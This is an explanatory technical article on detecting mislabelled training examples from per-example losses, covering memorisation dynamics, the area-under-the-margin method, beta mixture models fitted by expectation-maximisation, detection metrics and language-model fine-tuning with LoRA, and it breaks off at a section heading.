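# Finding mislabelled annotations from training losses: mixture models, small-loss selection and their limits in safety datasets

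## What label errors are and how a detector is scored

A supervised machine-learning model learns from examples paired with answers, called labels, such as a photograph labelled "cat" or a chatbot's reply labelled "unsafe". A label error is a wrong label. Some labels come from paid annotators, who get tired or lack the expertise the task needs. Others come from automatic sources, such as the search term that brought up a picture. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, cites estimates that 8.0% to 38.5% of labels in real-world datasets are wrong.

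A large neural network can fit every wrong label in its training set, which makes it less accurate on new data. Checking all the labels by hand costs about as much as labelling the data again, so researchers look for signals that point to suspicious labels and take little extra work to obtain. One such signal is the loss, a number that training already computes for each example. Early in training, the loss tends to stay high for examples with wrong labels.

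### Labels and losses

The true label of an example is the one it should have under the annotation rules. The observed label is the one in the dataset. An example is mislabelled when the two differ and clean when they agree. Dataset owners normally see only the observed labels, so research on detection needs data whose true labels have been established separately. A common choice is CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. CIFAR-10N adds new human labels to the same images, in versions with error rates from 9.0% to 40.2%.

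A classifier gives each class a probability. The per-example loss (in full, the cross-entropy loss of one example) is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the observed label:

| Probability of the observed label | Loss |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.05 | 3.00 |

Suppose a dataset labels a picture of a cat as "dog". A model that gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "dog" 0.05 classifies the picture correctly, but its loss against the recorded label is 3.00. With the correct label, the loss would be 0.11. A loss-based detector relies on that gap. If the model later memorises the wrong label and gives "dog" 0.9, the loss drops to 0.11 and the example looks correctly labelled.

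The moment of measurement therefore matters. An epoch is one pass of training through the whole dataset, and the warm-up is the first few epochs of ordinary training on all the data, after which the researcher reads the losses. Li, Socher and Hoi (2020), in *DivideMix*, a method for training on partly wrong labels, used a warm-up of 10 epochs on CIFAR-10, 30 on the hundred-class CIFAR-100 and a single epoch on Clothing1M, a set of a million photographs from shopping websites. (Engineers also say "warm-up" for a gradual rise of the learning rate at the start of training, which is a different thing.)

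### Kinds of label noise

Researchers call label errors "noise" and classify them by what the chance of an error depends on. With symmetric noise, every class has the same error rate and every wrong label is equally likely. With class-dependent noise, the true class affects both how often an example is mislabelled and which wrong label it gets. For example, annotators mislabel dogs as cats more often than as fish.

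A transition matrix describes both kinds. It has one row for each true class, and the row gives the probability of each observed label. Here is one for a dataset of chatbot replies, with invented numbers:

| True label | Observed "safe" | Observed "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Unsafe | 0.20 | 0.80 |

If the dataset has 9,000 safe replies and 1,000 unsafe ones, the annotators mark about 270 safe replies as unsafe and 200 unsafe replies as safe. The overall error rate is 4.7%, which does not show that a fifth of the unsafe replies are mislabelled. Under symmetric noise, both classes would have the same error rate.

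*Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (Zhu, Zhang and Ren, 2026) requires the two error rates to add up to less than 1. In the table they add up to 0.23. If they were 0.3 and 0.7, the two rows would be identical, and the observed label would carry no information about the true one.

With instance-dependent noise, the chance of an error varies between examples of the same class, so a single matrix cannot describe it. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a blurry X-ray, which is easier to mislabel than a sharp one. Real data often has this kind of noise. Song and colleagues report a statistical test on Clothing1M that firmly rejected the assumption that its errors depend on class alone.

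Papers use different names for the same type of label error, so it is safer to rely on a paper's definitions than on its terminology. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, classes instance-dependent errors as "noisy at random". An older survey by Frénay and Verleysen classes them as "noisy not at random", a term that Diochnos reserves for errors an adversary has chosen.

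### Errors, disagreements and vague rules

All of these definitions assume that the annotation rules determine a single label. They often do. If an annotator marks a clear picture of a frog as a truck, a second look is enough to establish the error. CIFAR-10H, another re-annotation of CIFAR-10, has about 51 human answers for each of 10,000 images. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) drew one of those answers at random for each image, and 5.1% of the resulting labels were wrong.

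Suppose 30 of 51 annotators say a joke is offensive. The other 21 may have read the joke carefully and understood the rule. If so, their disagreement is legitimate, because the rule leaves room for judgement and competent people can apply it differently. Learning theory has a similar formal object, the "probabilistic concept", in which an example has a probability for each label instead of one correct label. Calling the 21 answers errors means deciding that the majority defines the truth. A project may decide that, but it is a choice about the rule that a detector cannot make.

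A vague rule causes a different problem, because the annotators may never have had a common standard to apply. RVL-CDIP is a benchmark of 400,000 scanned documents in 16 categories such as "letter", "memo" and "resume". Its creators acknowledged that the categories overlap and published no definitions of them. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, wrote their own criteria, reviewed the whole collection against them and found about 10.5% of the labels wrong, ranging from 1.5% for resumes to 31.3% for letters. The 10.5% is an error rate relative to criteria written after the documents were labelled, and different criteria could give a different figure.

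RVL-CDIP also holds a warning for anyone who hopes to find errors through losses. The best reported accuracy on the benchmark is 98.8%, measured against the original labels. If the test portion has the same 10.5% error rate as the whole, that model disagrees with at most 1.2% of the labels and so reproduces at least 9.3 percentage points' worth of wrong ones. A model that predicts a wrong label with confidence has a small loss on it. (Some of this may be plain copying: 35.2% of the test documents have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set.)

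A raised loss can come from a wrong label or from an example on which annotators could reasonably disagree. If a model gives each of two defensible labels a probability of 0.5, its loss is 0.69 whichever label the dataset contains.

### Finding wrong labels and training despite them

Someone who doubts a dataset's labels may want a list of the wrong ones, to correct them or to judge the annotators, or may only want an accurate model. Researchers often pursue both goals at once and report the model's accuracy as evidence that they found the wrong labels.

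That inference is weak, because a method with no detector can reach an accuracy that a reader could easily credit to good detection. *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) compared several ways of training on CIFAR-10 with 20% noise. One was mixup, which trains on blends of two pictures and their labels and doesn't flag any labels as wrong. The paper's own method adds to mixup an estimate of how likely each label is to be wrong, taken from a mixture model of the losses. Mixup alone had the higher peak accuracy, 95.6% against 94.0%, but the lower accuracy at the end of training, 92.3% against 93.8%.

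*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels* offers a better-controlled comparison. Li and colleagues removed the examples that their audit had flagged, retrained, and gained an average of 11.6 points of test accuracy over 22 settings. Removing the same number of examples at random changed accuracy by at most two points, so the gain depended on which examples were removed. But confident learning, an older method that compares each label with the predictions of models that did not train on it, gave a similar gain even though its flags were less precise, so the accuracy figures alone would not have shown which method's flags were more precise.

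Good detection does not guarantee a good model either. In the benchmark *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (2024), how well a detector ranked suspicious labels did not by itself explain the accuracy of a model trained on the remaining data. The suspected reason is that the filtered data may be no longer representative of the original. Detection did tend to work better on datasets where the underlying classifier was good. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) warns that filtering could also remove a small class entirely. Although its title refers to detection, that paper scores detectors by the test loss of the model trained after filtering, which measures the quality of the model.

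The earlier *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (2011) aims to make classifiers more accurate, but it also tests the precision of its flags in a separate experiment.

### Precision, recall and ROC-AUC

A detector gives every example a suspicion score, such as its loss, and flags examples that score above a threshold. Precision is the share of flagged labels that are wrong. Recall is the share of wrong labels that the detector flags. A lower threshold flags more of the wrong labels, but also more of the correct ones.

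Precision also depends on how common errors are. Take a detector that flags 80% of wrong labels and 5% of clean ones, and run it on two datasets of 10,000 examples:

| | 2,000 labels wrong | 100 labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels flagged | 1,600 | 80 |
| Clean labels flagged | 400 | 495 |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 80% | 14% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. But the second column has 9,900 clean labels, and the detector wrongly flags 5% of them, or 495, compared with the 80 real errors it finds. A reviewer would open about seven examples for every error found.

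The number of flags is also a poor guide to the number of errors. In the first column, the detector flags 2,000 examples, which matches the true number of errors only because it happens to miss 400 errors and raise 400 false alarms. In the second, it flags 575, almost six times the true number.

Papers on training with noisy labels sometimes apply these terms to the clean labels a method keeps rather than the errors it flags. Song and colleagues define "label precision" as the share of clean labels among the examples kept. By that measure the detector above scores 95% in the first column and 99.8% in the second, even though the precision of its flags falls sharply. Keeping every example in the second dataset would score 99%.

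ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, scores a detector without fixing a threshold. As the threshold moves from strict to lax, the curve plots recall against the share of clean examples flagged. The area under it equals the probability that a random mislabelled example scores higher than a random clean one, with ties counted as half. Random scoring gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Because each comparison is between one mislabelled example and one clean one, ROC-AUC does not depend on how rare errors are and would be the same for both columns above. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) does change with the error rate.

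Both areas under the curve measure how well a detector ranks examples, but a user also has to choose a threshold. In *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026), confident learning often had an AUPRC close to that of the paper's own method. However, its built-in thresholds were so strict that it found only 42.3% of the mislabelled images in PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays. *A Human-in-the-Loop Label Error Detection Framework Applied to Arabic-Script HTR Datasets* (2026), which uses handwriting data, reports high precision but recall under 30% at the strictest thresholds. At looser thresholds, the false alarms were valid samples that were hard to read.

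In a 2026 audit by Li and colleagues, models trained for 40 epochs on a version of CIFAR-10N with 40.2% of its labels wrong had fitted at least 99% of the wrong labels. Ranking examples by loss still detected the errors with a ROC-AUC of 0.73 to 0.76, well above chance, but flagging each example whose label the model did not predict caught at most 1% of them.

### What a noise percentage means

Many experiments corrupt some of the labels in a clean dataset so that the experimenter knows exactly which ones are wrong. Symmetric noise is added under one of two conventions. In the first, which Arazo and colleagues mostly follow, the experimenter picks a percentage of the examples and gives each a random label from all the classes, including the true one. In the second, the new label must differ from the true one.

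With ten classes, a tenth of the unrestricted draws land on the true label, so "80% noise" means 72% wrong labels under the first convention and 80% under the second. In general, the first convention makes a share p × (1 − 1/c) of the labels wrong, where p is the stated percentage and c is the number of classes. At 80% noise, the difference between the conventions is negligible for CIFAR-100 (79.2% wrong under the first) but large for a two-class dataset of safe and unsafe replies (40% wrong).

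Eight points may sound minor, but at this level of noise they are not. These are accuracies on CIFAR-10 at a stated 80%:

| Method | True label allowed | True label excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Arazo and colleagues, main method | 86.8% | 46.3% |
| Arazo and colleagues, variant for extreme noise | 82.4% | 74.1% |
| DivideMix, by Li and colleagues | 93.2% | 79.8% |

The conversion seems to account for these drops. A dataset with 80% of its labels truly wrong has 88.9% noise under the first convention. Under that convention, the main method of Arazo and colleagues scored 71.6% at 85% noise and 40.8% at 90%. Its score of 46.3% with 80% of labels truly wrong falls between those two. The other two methods fit the same pattern.

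With ten classes and a stated noise rate of 90%, excluding the true label from the random replacements makes all ten labels equally likely whatever the picture shows, so a model can learn nothing from them. If the true label is allowed, it still appears 19% of the time, against 9% for each of the others, which is how DivideMix could reach 76.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at "90% noise".

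## Why wrong labels tend to have high loss early in training

Losses help detect wrong labels because a network first learns patterns that many examples share and only later memorises individual labels. Memorising an example here means fitting its observed label without support from any pattern in the rest of the data.

### Experiments with random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, measured how much a network can memorise. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random class and trained ordinary image classifiers with the same settings they used for the true labels. A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.6 million weights, reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels. Its accuracy on test images was 9.78%, no better than guessing among ten classes. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network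 fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 classes.

When Zhang and colleagues randomised some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set at every noise level, but they took longer as the noise increased. On fully random labels, the loss was slow to start falling, then fell quickly. The time a network takes to reach a low loss may therefore be evidence of whether a label is right, even though the low final loss is not.

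To study that timing, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, trained a small network on handwritten digits for one epoch, repeated this from 100 random starting points, and recorded how often the network misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real labels, the network got many examples right in almost every run and others wrong in almost every run. With random labels, error rates varied much less between examples. An ordinary "7" looks like thousands of other pictures with the same label, so the network learns it early wherever it starts. When labels are random, most similar pictures have different labels, so learning them doesn't help the network learn this one.

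In a further experiment, Arpit and colleagues gave 20% to 80% of the training examples random labels. Accuracy on validation data peaked before the network had fitted its training set, then declined as the network fitted the random labels. The boundaries between its predicted classes also became more intricate, with a growing share of pictures so close to a boundary that an invisibly small change to the pixels would change the prediction.

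These results describe whole datasets. In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) plotted clean and mislabelled examples separately for a standard image network trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random. Early in training, the network predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled pictures, so their loss against the wrong labels was high. Later it predicted the wrong labels, and the loss fell.

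### How the gradients produce the gap

Training repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In a linear classifier, which scores each class by a weighted sum of the input features, one example pushes the weights of class c by an amount proportional to

(y_c − p_c) × x

Here x is the example's features, p_c is the probability the model gives to class c, and y_c is 1 if c is the observed label and 0 otherwise. An example changes the model's weights more when the predicted probabilities are further from its observed label.

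Suppose a ten-class dataset has 1,000 pictures of cats. Of these, 800 are labelled "cat" and the remaining 200 are spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, about 22 each. Consider only the features that all cats share. An untrained model gives every class a probability of 0.1, so each of the 800 correctly labelled pictures pushes the cat score up by 0.9 and each of the 200 mislabelled ones pushes it down by 0.1. The net push is 720 − 20 = 700 upwards. For the dog score, 22 pictures push up by 0.9 and the other 978 push down by 0.1, a net push of about 78 downwards. Training therefore raises the probability the model gives to "cat" for all 1,000 pictures, including the 22 labelled "dog".

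If the model had only these shared features, it would settle at a probability of 0.8 for "cat" and about 0.02 for each other class:

| | Before training | Shared features learned | Every label memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of a cat labelled "cat" | 2.30 | 0.22 | near 0 |
| Loss of a cat labelled "dog" | 2.30 | 3.81 | near 0 |

The mislabelled cat's loss rises as the model improves. The gap is this wide because the wrong labels are scattered across classes, so the model gives each wrong class little probability. If all 200 wrong labels were "dog", the model would settle at a probability of 0.2 for "dog", and the mislabelled cats would have a loss of 1.61.

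The same arithmetic explains why the signal fades. At the balance point, 800 clean pictures each push the cat score up by 0.2 and 200 mislabelled ones each push it down by 0.8. The totals are equal, so the network can't lower the loss any further using the shared features. But each mislabelled picture now pushes four times as hard as a clean one. Every picture also has details of its own, such as a particular sofa in the background, and no other picture counteracts its push on those details. The network memorises pictures by using these details to lower the remaining loss.

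Liu and colleagues proved a version of this for a linear classifier with two classes. Their data form two clouds of points in a space with almost as many dimensions as there are examples, and a fixed share of the points get random labels. If the clouds are tight enough, then early in training the classifier almost certainly moves towards the correct boundary and predicts the true labels of more of the mislabelled points. During this phase, clean examples contribute less and less to the gradient and mislabelled examples contribute more. If training continues indefinitely, the classifier memorises every wrong label.

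So the effect does not require a deep network. For deep networks, the formula has the same term, y − p, multiplied by the sensitivity of the network's outputs to each weight. The explanation is therefore plausible for deep networks too, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

### How long the signal lasts

Before training, every example in a ten-class dataset has a loss of about 2.30 and every example in a hundred-class dataset about 4.61, whatever its label. If the warm-up is too short, the losses stay close to those values. DivideMix used a longer warm-up on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, possibly because CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many images per class.

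If the warm-up is too long, the network memorises the errors. In *Using Early-Learning Regularization to Classify Real-World Noisy Data* (2021), a network trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric noise had memorised almost all the wrong labels by epoch 50. Memorisation also lowers test accuracy. In *Learning from Noisy Labels via Dynamic Loss Thresholding* (2021), Yang, Jin and colleagues report that with ordinary training on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from a peak of 88.1% to 81.7% at the end of training with 20% symmetric noise, and from 77.7% to 44.9% with 60% noise.

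A number of epochs is hard to interpret without the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. In the theorem of Liu and colleagues, the minimum length of the early phase, counted in steps, is proportional to 1 divided by the step size, so halving the step size doubles the guaranteed minimum. Smaller steps also slow the learning of the shared patterns, so it takes more of them before the losses can be used to detect wrong labels.

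Many training recipes start with a high learning rate and cut it sharply later. The high rate keeps the weights from settling into the precise values that memorisation requires. In *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (2020), Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues therefore stop collecting their signal just before the first cut, which in most recipes comes about halfway through training.

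In experiments by Arpit and colleagues, wider networks needed fewer epochs to fit noisy data, and larger datasets took longer. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, was the most effective of the standard techniques they compared at slowing memorisation without hurting accuracy on real data.

Trying several warm-up lengths and keeping the one that detects errors best requires a set of verified labels, which most people looking for label errors don't have. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) calls this tuning a significant challenge. One substitute that needs no clean labels is to count how many predictions change from one epoch to the next and stop the warm-up when that count reaches its first local minimum.

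Liu and colleagues keep the signal from fading by adding a term to the loss that rewards agreement with the model's earlier predictions. For a cat mislabelled as a dog, those predictions mostly favour "cat", so the new term offsets the push towards "dog". When the 2021 study added this term, the network memorised only a small fraction of the wrong labels. The approach relies on the early predictions being right.

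### Signals that use the whole of training

A single reading of the losses depends on choosing the right epoch. Several methods avoid that choice by combining readings from many epochs.

The best known is the area under the margin, or AUM, from Pleiss and colleagues. It uses logits, the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities. The margin is the logit of the observed label minus the highest logit among the other classes, and AUM is its average over T epochs:

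AUM = (1/T) × Σ_t [ z_y(t) − max_{i≠y} z_i(t) ]

Here z_i(t) is the logit of class i at epoch t and y is the observed label. If a picture of a cat labelled "dog" has a logit of 1 for "dog" and 4 for "cat", its margin in that epoch is −3. Averaging was necessary because the margins of one clean and one mislabelled picture crossed several times during training, while their running averages stayed apart after the first few epochs.

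The harder problem is where to put the threshold. Zero looks natural, since a negative margin means that the model prefers another class. But with 40% noise on CIFAR-100, up to 40% of the clean examples had a negative AUM. Pleiss and colleagues instead measure what a wrong label looks like on the dataset at hand, by adding some wrong labels of their own:

1. In a dataset of N examples and c classes, pick N/(c + 1) examples at random and give them the label of a new, fake class. With 45,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, that is about 4,090.
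2. Train the network with one extra output until just before the first cut in the learning rate, and compute the AUM of every example.
3. Find the AUM value that 99% of the fake-class examples fall below.
4. Flag every other example at or below that value.
5. Repeat with a different fake class, to test the examples that were in the first one.

The fake class has no pattern of its own, so the network can fit it only by memorising its examples. Assigning examples to a fake class is also safer than giving them random existing labels, because a random label might correct an example that was already mislabelled. The two half-length runs together take about as much compute as training the network once.

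With symmetric noise, precision and recall were at least 90% at high noise levels. All the methods compared did worst at low noise on datasets with many classes. The fake class is also a poor model of systematic errors. If annotators label 40% of birds as dogs, a network learns to give "dog" a sizeable probability for any bird, so the mislabelled birds have higher margins than the fake-class examples and the threshold misses them. Recall was lower at 30% and 40% noise of this kind.

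AUM also flags examples that are not errors. On CIFAR-100 with 20% noise, a model trained without the flagged examples had a test error of 34.5%, lower than the 35.5% of a model trained on exactly the correctly labelled examples. Pleiss and colleagues suspect that the method also removes pictures that were already mislabelled or ambiguous in the original dataset. It flagged 13% of CIFAR-100 with no added noise.

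The area under the loss curve is a simpler measure, the average of an example's loss over all the readings. Steele (2026), in *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, took 39 readings over five epochs. An example that the network memorises late has a high average even when its final loss is near zero.

Yang and colleagues use memorisation by subtracting each example's late loss from its early loss. A clean example's loss might fall from 0.3 to 0.01, a difference of 0.29, while a mislabelled example's might fall from 3.5 to 0.1, a difference of 3.4. They fit a two-part Gaussian mixture to these differences to estimate how much of the dataset is mislabelled. The method works only if the network eventually fits the wrong labels. If training stops early or strong regularisation prevents memorisation, a mislabelled example's loss can be high both early and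 late, so the difference is small.

*Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts the epochs in which the model's prediction differs from the observed label, instead of using the size of the loss. An example that the network fits from epoch 5 onwards ends with a count of about 4, and one that it memorises at epoch 50 ends with about 49. The count never falls, so later memorisation doesn't erase it. On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, the counts still separated clean from mislabelled examples after 100 epochs, when the losses had largely converged.

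This count differs from the older "forgetting" count, which records how often a model's prediction stops matching the label. In the early epochs, the model may never predict "dog" for a clear picture of a cat labelled "dog". The picture's forgetting count is then zero, just like that of an easy clean example.

*On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tracks the entropy of a model's predictions on medical images during training. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the classes. It falls steadily for clean examples and stays relatively high for mislabelled ones. The paper reports better detection than existing methods on four datasets.

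### Pretrained models

Most of these experiments trained a network from random weights. It is now common to fine-tune a pretrained model instead, which means taking a model that has already learned general features from other data and training it briefly on the task. A pretrained model needs fewer epochs to learn the shared patterns, and it may also need fewer to memorise the wrong labels.

The 2025 paper by Zhang and colleagues gives some idea of the time scale. They fine-tuned a pretrained image network on CIFAR-100 with 40% instance-dependent noise, read a signal after one to eight epochs, and used it to guide a second stage of training. The figures appear to be final test accuracies in per cent:

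| Signal | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 4 epochs | 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 78.2 | 76.9 | 74.6 | 68.8 |
| Count of wrong predictions | 82.7 | 83.6 | 82.6 | 81.5 |

The loss was most useful after the first epoch and became less useful at every later measurement. With 60% symmetric noise, accuracy peaked at 81.1% after two epochs and fell to 76.3% after eight. These accuracies are indirect evidence about detection, but a warm-up of 10 or 30 epochs, as in older work, would probably be far too long here.

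Pretraining can help even without outside data. *Pre-train to Gain* (2025) first trains a network on the same noisy dataset without using its labels, and finds that the network then detects label errors better. This stage gives the network useful features without letting it memorise wrong labels.

#### Ranking text by the loss of a language model

The simplest way to avoid the problem of memorisation is to measure the loss on examples that the model did not train on. In *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) fine-tuned a pretrained language model on the training part of a dataset, then treated the validation or test examples with the highest loss as probable errors. For most experiments they used DeBERTa-v3-base, which is small by current standards. They also tried averaging the predictions of three such models.

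Their comparison was confident learning on top of older, simpler classifiers. These are the areas under the precision-recall curve:

| Dataset | Confident learning | One language model | Three averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Word classes in tweets, 5% errors | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI), 5% errors | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

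In the tweets, checking the 10% of items with the highest loss would find 88% of the errors. Most of the gain seems to come from the better model. When Chong and colleagues applied confident learning to the language models' predictions, the results hardly changed. Across many settings, models with a lower loss on the task were also better at finding errors.

The errors in the tweets and sentence pairs came from real annotators who had disagreed with the final label, which makes them harder to detect than random errors. When Chong and colleagues put random errors into the tweets, those errors had high, distinctive losses. The losses on human errors varied widely and overlapped much more with those of clean items. Human errors depend on the text, so a model can learn them as if they were patterns.

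Image data shows a similar difference. The 2026 audit by Li and colleagues computes a "label-swap score" from a trained model instead of using early losses. With a small vision transformer on CIFAR-100, the score's ROC-AUC averaged 0.993 for symmetric noise and 0.912 for human errors. On the CIFAR-10N labels with 40.2% errors, it averaged 0.965, far above the audit's results for ranking by loss, so a trained model can retain evidence of errors that is mostly missing from its losses.

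#### Fine-tuned large language models

Language models also learn patterns before they memorise errors. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained them on tasks such as addition with some wrong answers mixed in, for example 3012 + 2473 = 7143. The models first learned to add, and only later began to reproduce the wrong answers. By the end, they solved almost all new problems correctly and reproduced almost all the wrong answers from training. *Weed Out, Then Harvest* (2025) found the same order when fine-tuning on a question-classification dataset.

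LoRA, a common way to fine-tune large models, freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. For a weight matrix with d rows and k columns, the correction is the product of two thin matrices with r × (d + k) entries in total, where r is the rank. With d = k = 4,096 and r = 4, that is 32,768 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* (2026) proves that a correction of fixed rank cannot memorise every possible labelling once the dataset is large enough. It also derives an early phase of clean learning whose length depends on the noise rate and the rank. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which LoRA and similar methods generally coped better than full fine-tuning with noise rates of 20% to 60%.

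If LoRA limits memorisation, wrong labels should keep a high loss for longer, but other examples may too. Steele fine-tuned six language models, the largest with 3 billion parameters, on sentence pairs that had each been labelled by 100 people. Under full fine-tuning, the loss fell on every group of examples. Under LoRA, it fell on most of the pairs that people agreed about and rose on those they disagreed about. The rise was about 0.17 and stayed almost the same when Steele replaced the majority label with the full distribution of 100 answers, so bad majority labels do not explain it.

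A detector that looks for high or rising losses under LoRA would therefore tend to flag disputed examples, whose labels may be defensible. Steele also gave random labels to 30% and then 60% of the agreed examples, and their average area under the loss curve rose only from 0.719 to 0.726 and then 0.728. These group averages don't show how well the curve would pick out individual errors.

*Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (2026) treats examples that a large language model keeps getting wrong as failures to learn, sorts them into five types and proposes a remedy for each. Someone who thought the same examples were mislabelled would delete or relabel them. The loss alone doesn't show which interpretation is right.

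## Fitting a mixture model to the losses

Sorting a dataset by loss puts the suspicious labels at the top but doesn't show how far down the list the errors go. A mixture model can estimate this without any verified labels. It treats the histogram of losses as the sum of two overlapping distributions, a low-loss one for clean examples and a high-loss one for mislabelled examples, and estimates how much each contributes at every loss. This gives each example a noise posterior, which is the probability, under the fitted model, that an example with that loss is mislabelled.

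### From a loss to a noise posterior

Arazo and colleagues use two beta distributions. Once the warm-up is over, they repeat these steps after every epoch:

1. Run every training example through the network and compute its cross-entropy loss against the observed label.
2. Divide all the losses by the largest one, so that they lie between 0 and 1.
3. Raise any value below 0.0001 to 0.0001 and lower any value above 0.9999 to 0.9999, because the calculations become unstable near 0 and 1.
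4. Fit the two beta distributions to these values.
5. Compute each example's noise posterior from the fit.

The beta distribution describes quantities between 0 and 1. Its density at a normalised loss ℓ is

p(ℓ | α, β) = [Γ(α + β) / (Γ(α) × Γ(β))] × ℓ^(α − 1) × (1 − ℓ)^(β − 1)

The positive numbers α and β set the shape of the curve. Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial, and the fraction containing it makes the area under the curve equal to 1. Beta(1, 9) is highest at zero and falls steeply, much like the distribution of clean examples' losses after a good warm-up. Beta(4, 4) is a symmetrical hump centred on 0.5.

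The mixture gives each distribution a weight λ, and the two weights add up to 1. Bayes' rule then gives the noise posterior:

P(wrong | ℓ) = λ_wrong × p(ℓ | wrong) / [λ_clean × p(ℓ | clean) + λ_wrong × p(ℓ | wrong)]

Suppose the fit gives the clean losses a Beta(1, 9) distribution with weight 0.8 and the wrong ones a Beta(4, 4) distribution with weight 0.2:

| Normalised loss | Clean: weight × density | Wrong: weight × density | Noise posterior |
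|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 1.21 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.94 |

The posterior also depends on the rest of the dataset, through the mixture weights. If only 1% of the labels were wrong and the two distributions stayed the same, an example with a loss of 0.4 would have a noise posterior of 0.11 instead of 0.76.

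### Expectation-maximisation

Computing the posteriors requires the weights and shapes of the two distributions, which would be easier to estimate if we knew which examples were clean. Expectation-maximisation (EM) therefore starts from a guess and alternates between computing the posteriors and estimating the weights and shapes.

The E-step holds the weights and shapes fixed and uses Bayes' rule to split each example between the components. The share of example i that goes to component k is γ_k(ℓ_i), where k is either "clean" or "wrong". In the table above, an example with a loss of 0.3 counts as 0.62 of a clean example and 0.38 of a mislabelled one.

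The M-step holds these shares fixed and updates the distributions. It first computes a weighted mean and a weighted variance of the losses for each component:

m_k = Σ_i γ_k(ℓ_i) × ℓ_i / Σ_i γ_k(ℓ_i)

s_k² = Σ_i γ_k(ℓ_i) × (ℓ_i − m_k)² / Σ_i γ_k(ℓ_i)

It then picks the beta distribution with that mean and variance, and sets the weight to the component's average share of the N examples:

α_k = m_k × [m_k × (1 − m_k) / s_k² − 1]

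β_k = α_k × (1 − m_k) / m_k

λ_k = (1/N) × Σ_i γ_k(ℓ_i)

For example, a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.00818 give α = 0.1 × (0.09/0.00818 − 1) = 1 and β = 1 × 0.9/0.1 = 9.

Standard EM chooses the parameters that make the data most probable, which guarantees that no round makes the fit worse. Matching the mean and variance is simpler but doesn't have that guarantee, though this seems to matter little in practice. Arazo and colleagues stop after 10 rounds. When they tried 5 and 20 on CIFAR-10 with 80% noise, the final classifier's accuracy changed by at most 0.6 points.

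EM finds two groups of losses without using any true labels. The researcher then assumes that the group with the higher mean contains the mislabelled examples.

### The noise rate and the threshold

The average noise posterior over the dataset is an estimate of the share of labels that are wrong. In the example it is 0.2, or 2,000 wrong labels in a dataset of 10,000. Counting the examples above some threshold gives a different answer, as these figures from the same two distributions show:

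| Flag if the noise posterior exceeds | Equivalent loss | Wrong labels flagged (of 2,000) | Clean labels flagged (of 8,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 1,670 | 224 |
| 0.05 | 0.17 | 1,959 | 1,440 |

The 0.5 threshold suits someone who wants a list of probable errors, since 88% of the labels it flags are wrong. The 0.05 threshold discards 18% of the clean examples, but only 41 of the 6,601 examples it keeps are mislabelled, so it is better for producing clean training data. *Is your noise correction noisy?* (2022) uses this stricter rule with a mixture of two Gaussians, counting an example as clean only if its probability of being clean is above 0.95. It also compares the training loss with other signals, which flagged much the same errors as the loss when the noise was synthetic but were less accurate on real errors.

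Memorisation makes the estimated noise rate less reliable as training goes on. As a remedy, Song and colleagues describe fitting the mixture to the sum of each example's losses over all the epochs so far.

Another way to estimate the rate does without a mixture. Split the data in half, train a network on one half and measure its accuracy against the observed labels of the other. If the network reproduces the noise it was trained on, its prediction matches the observed label either when both are right or when both are wrong in the same way. For symmetric noise with rate τ and c classes, this gives

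accuracy = (1 − τ)² + τ² / (c − 1)

With ten classes, an accuracy of 64.4% implies a noise rate of 20%. The formula depends on the kind of noise. If each class has only one possible wrong label, a 20% noise rate gives an accuracy of 68%. *Robust Learning by Self-Transition for Handling Noisy Labels* (2020) tried both approaches and kept the mixture fitted to summed losses because it performed better.

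### Using the posterior during training

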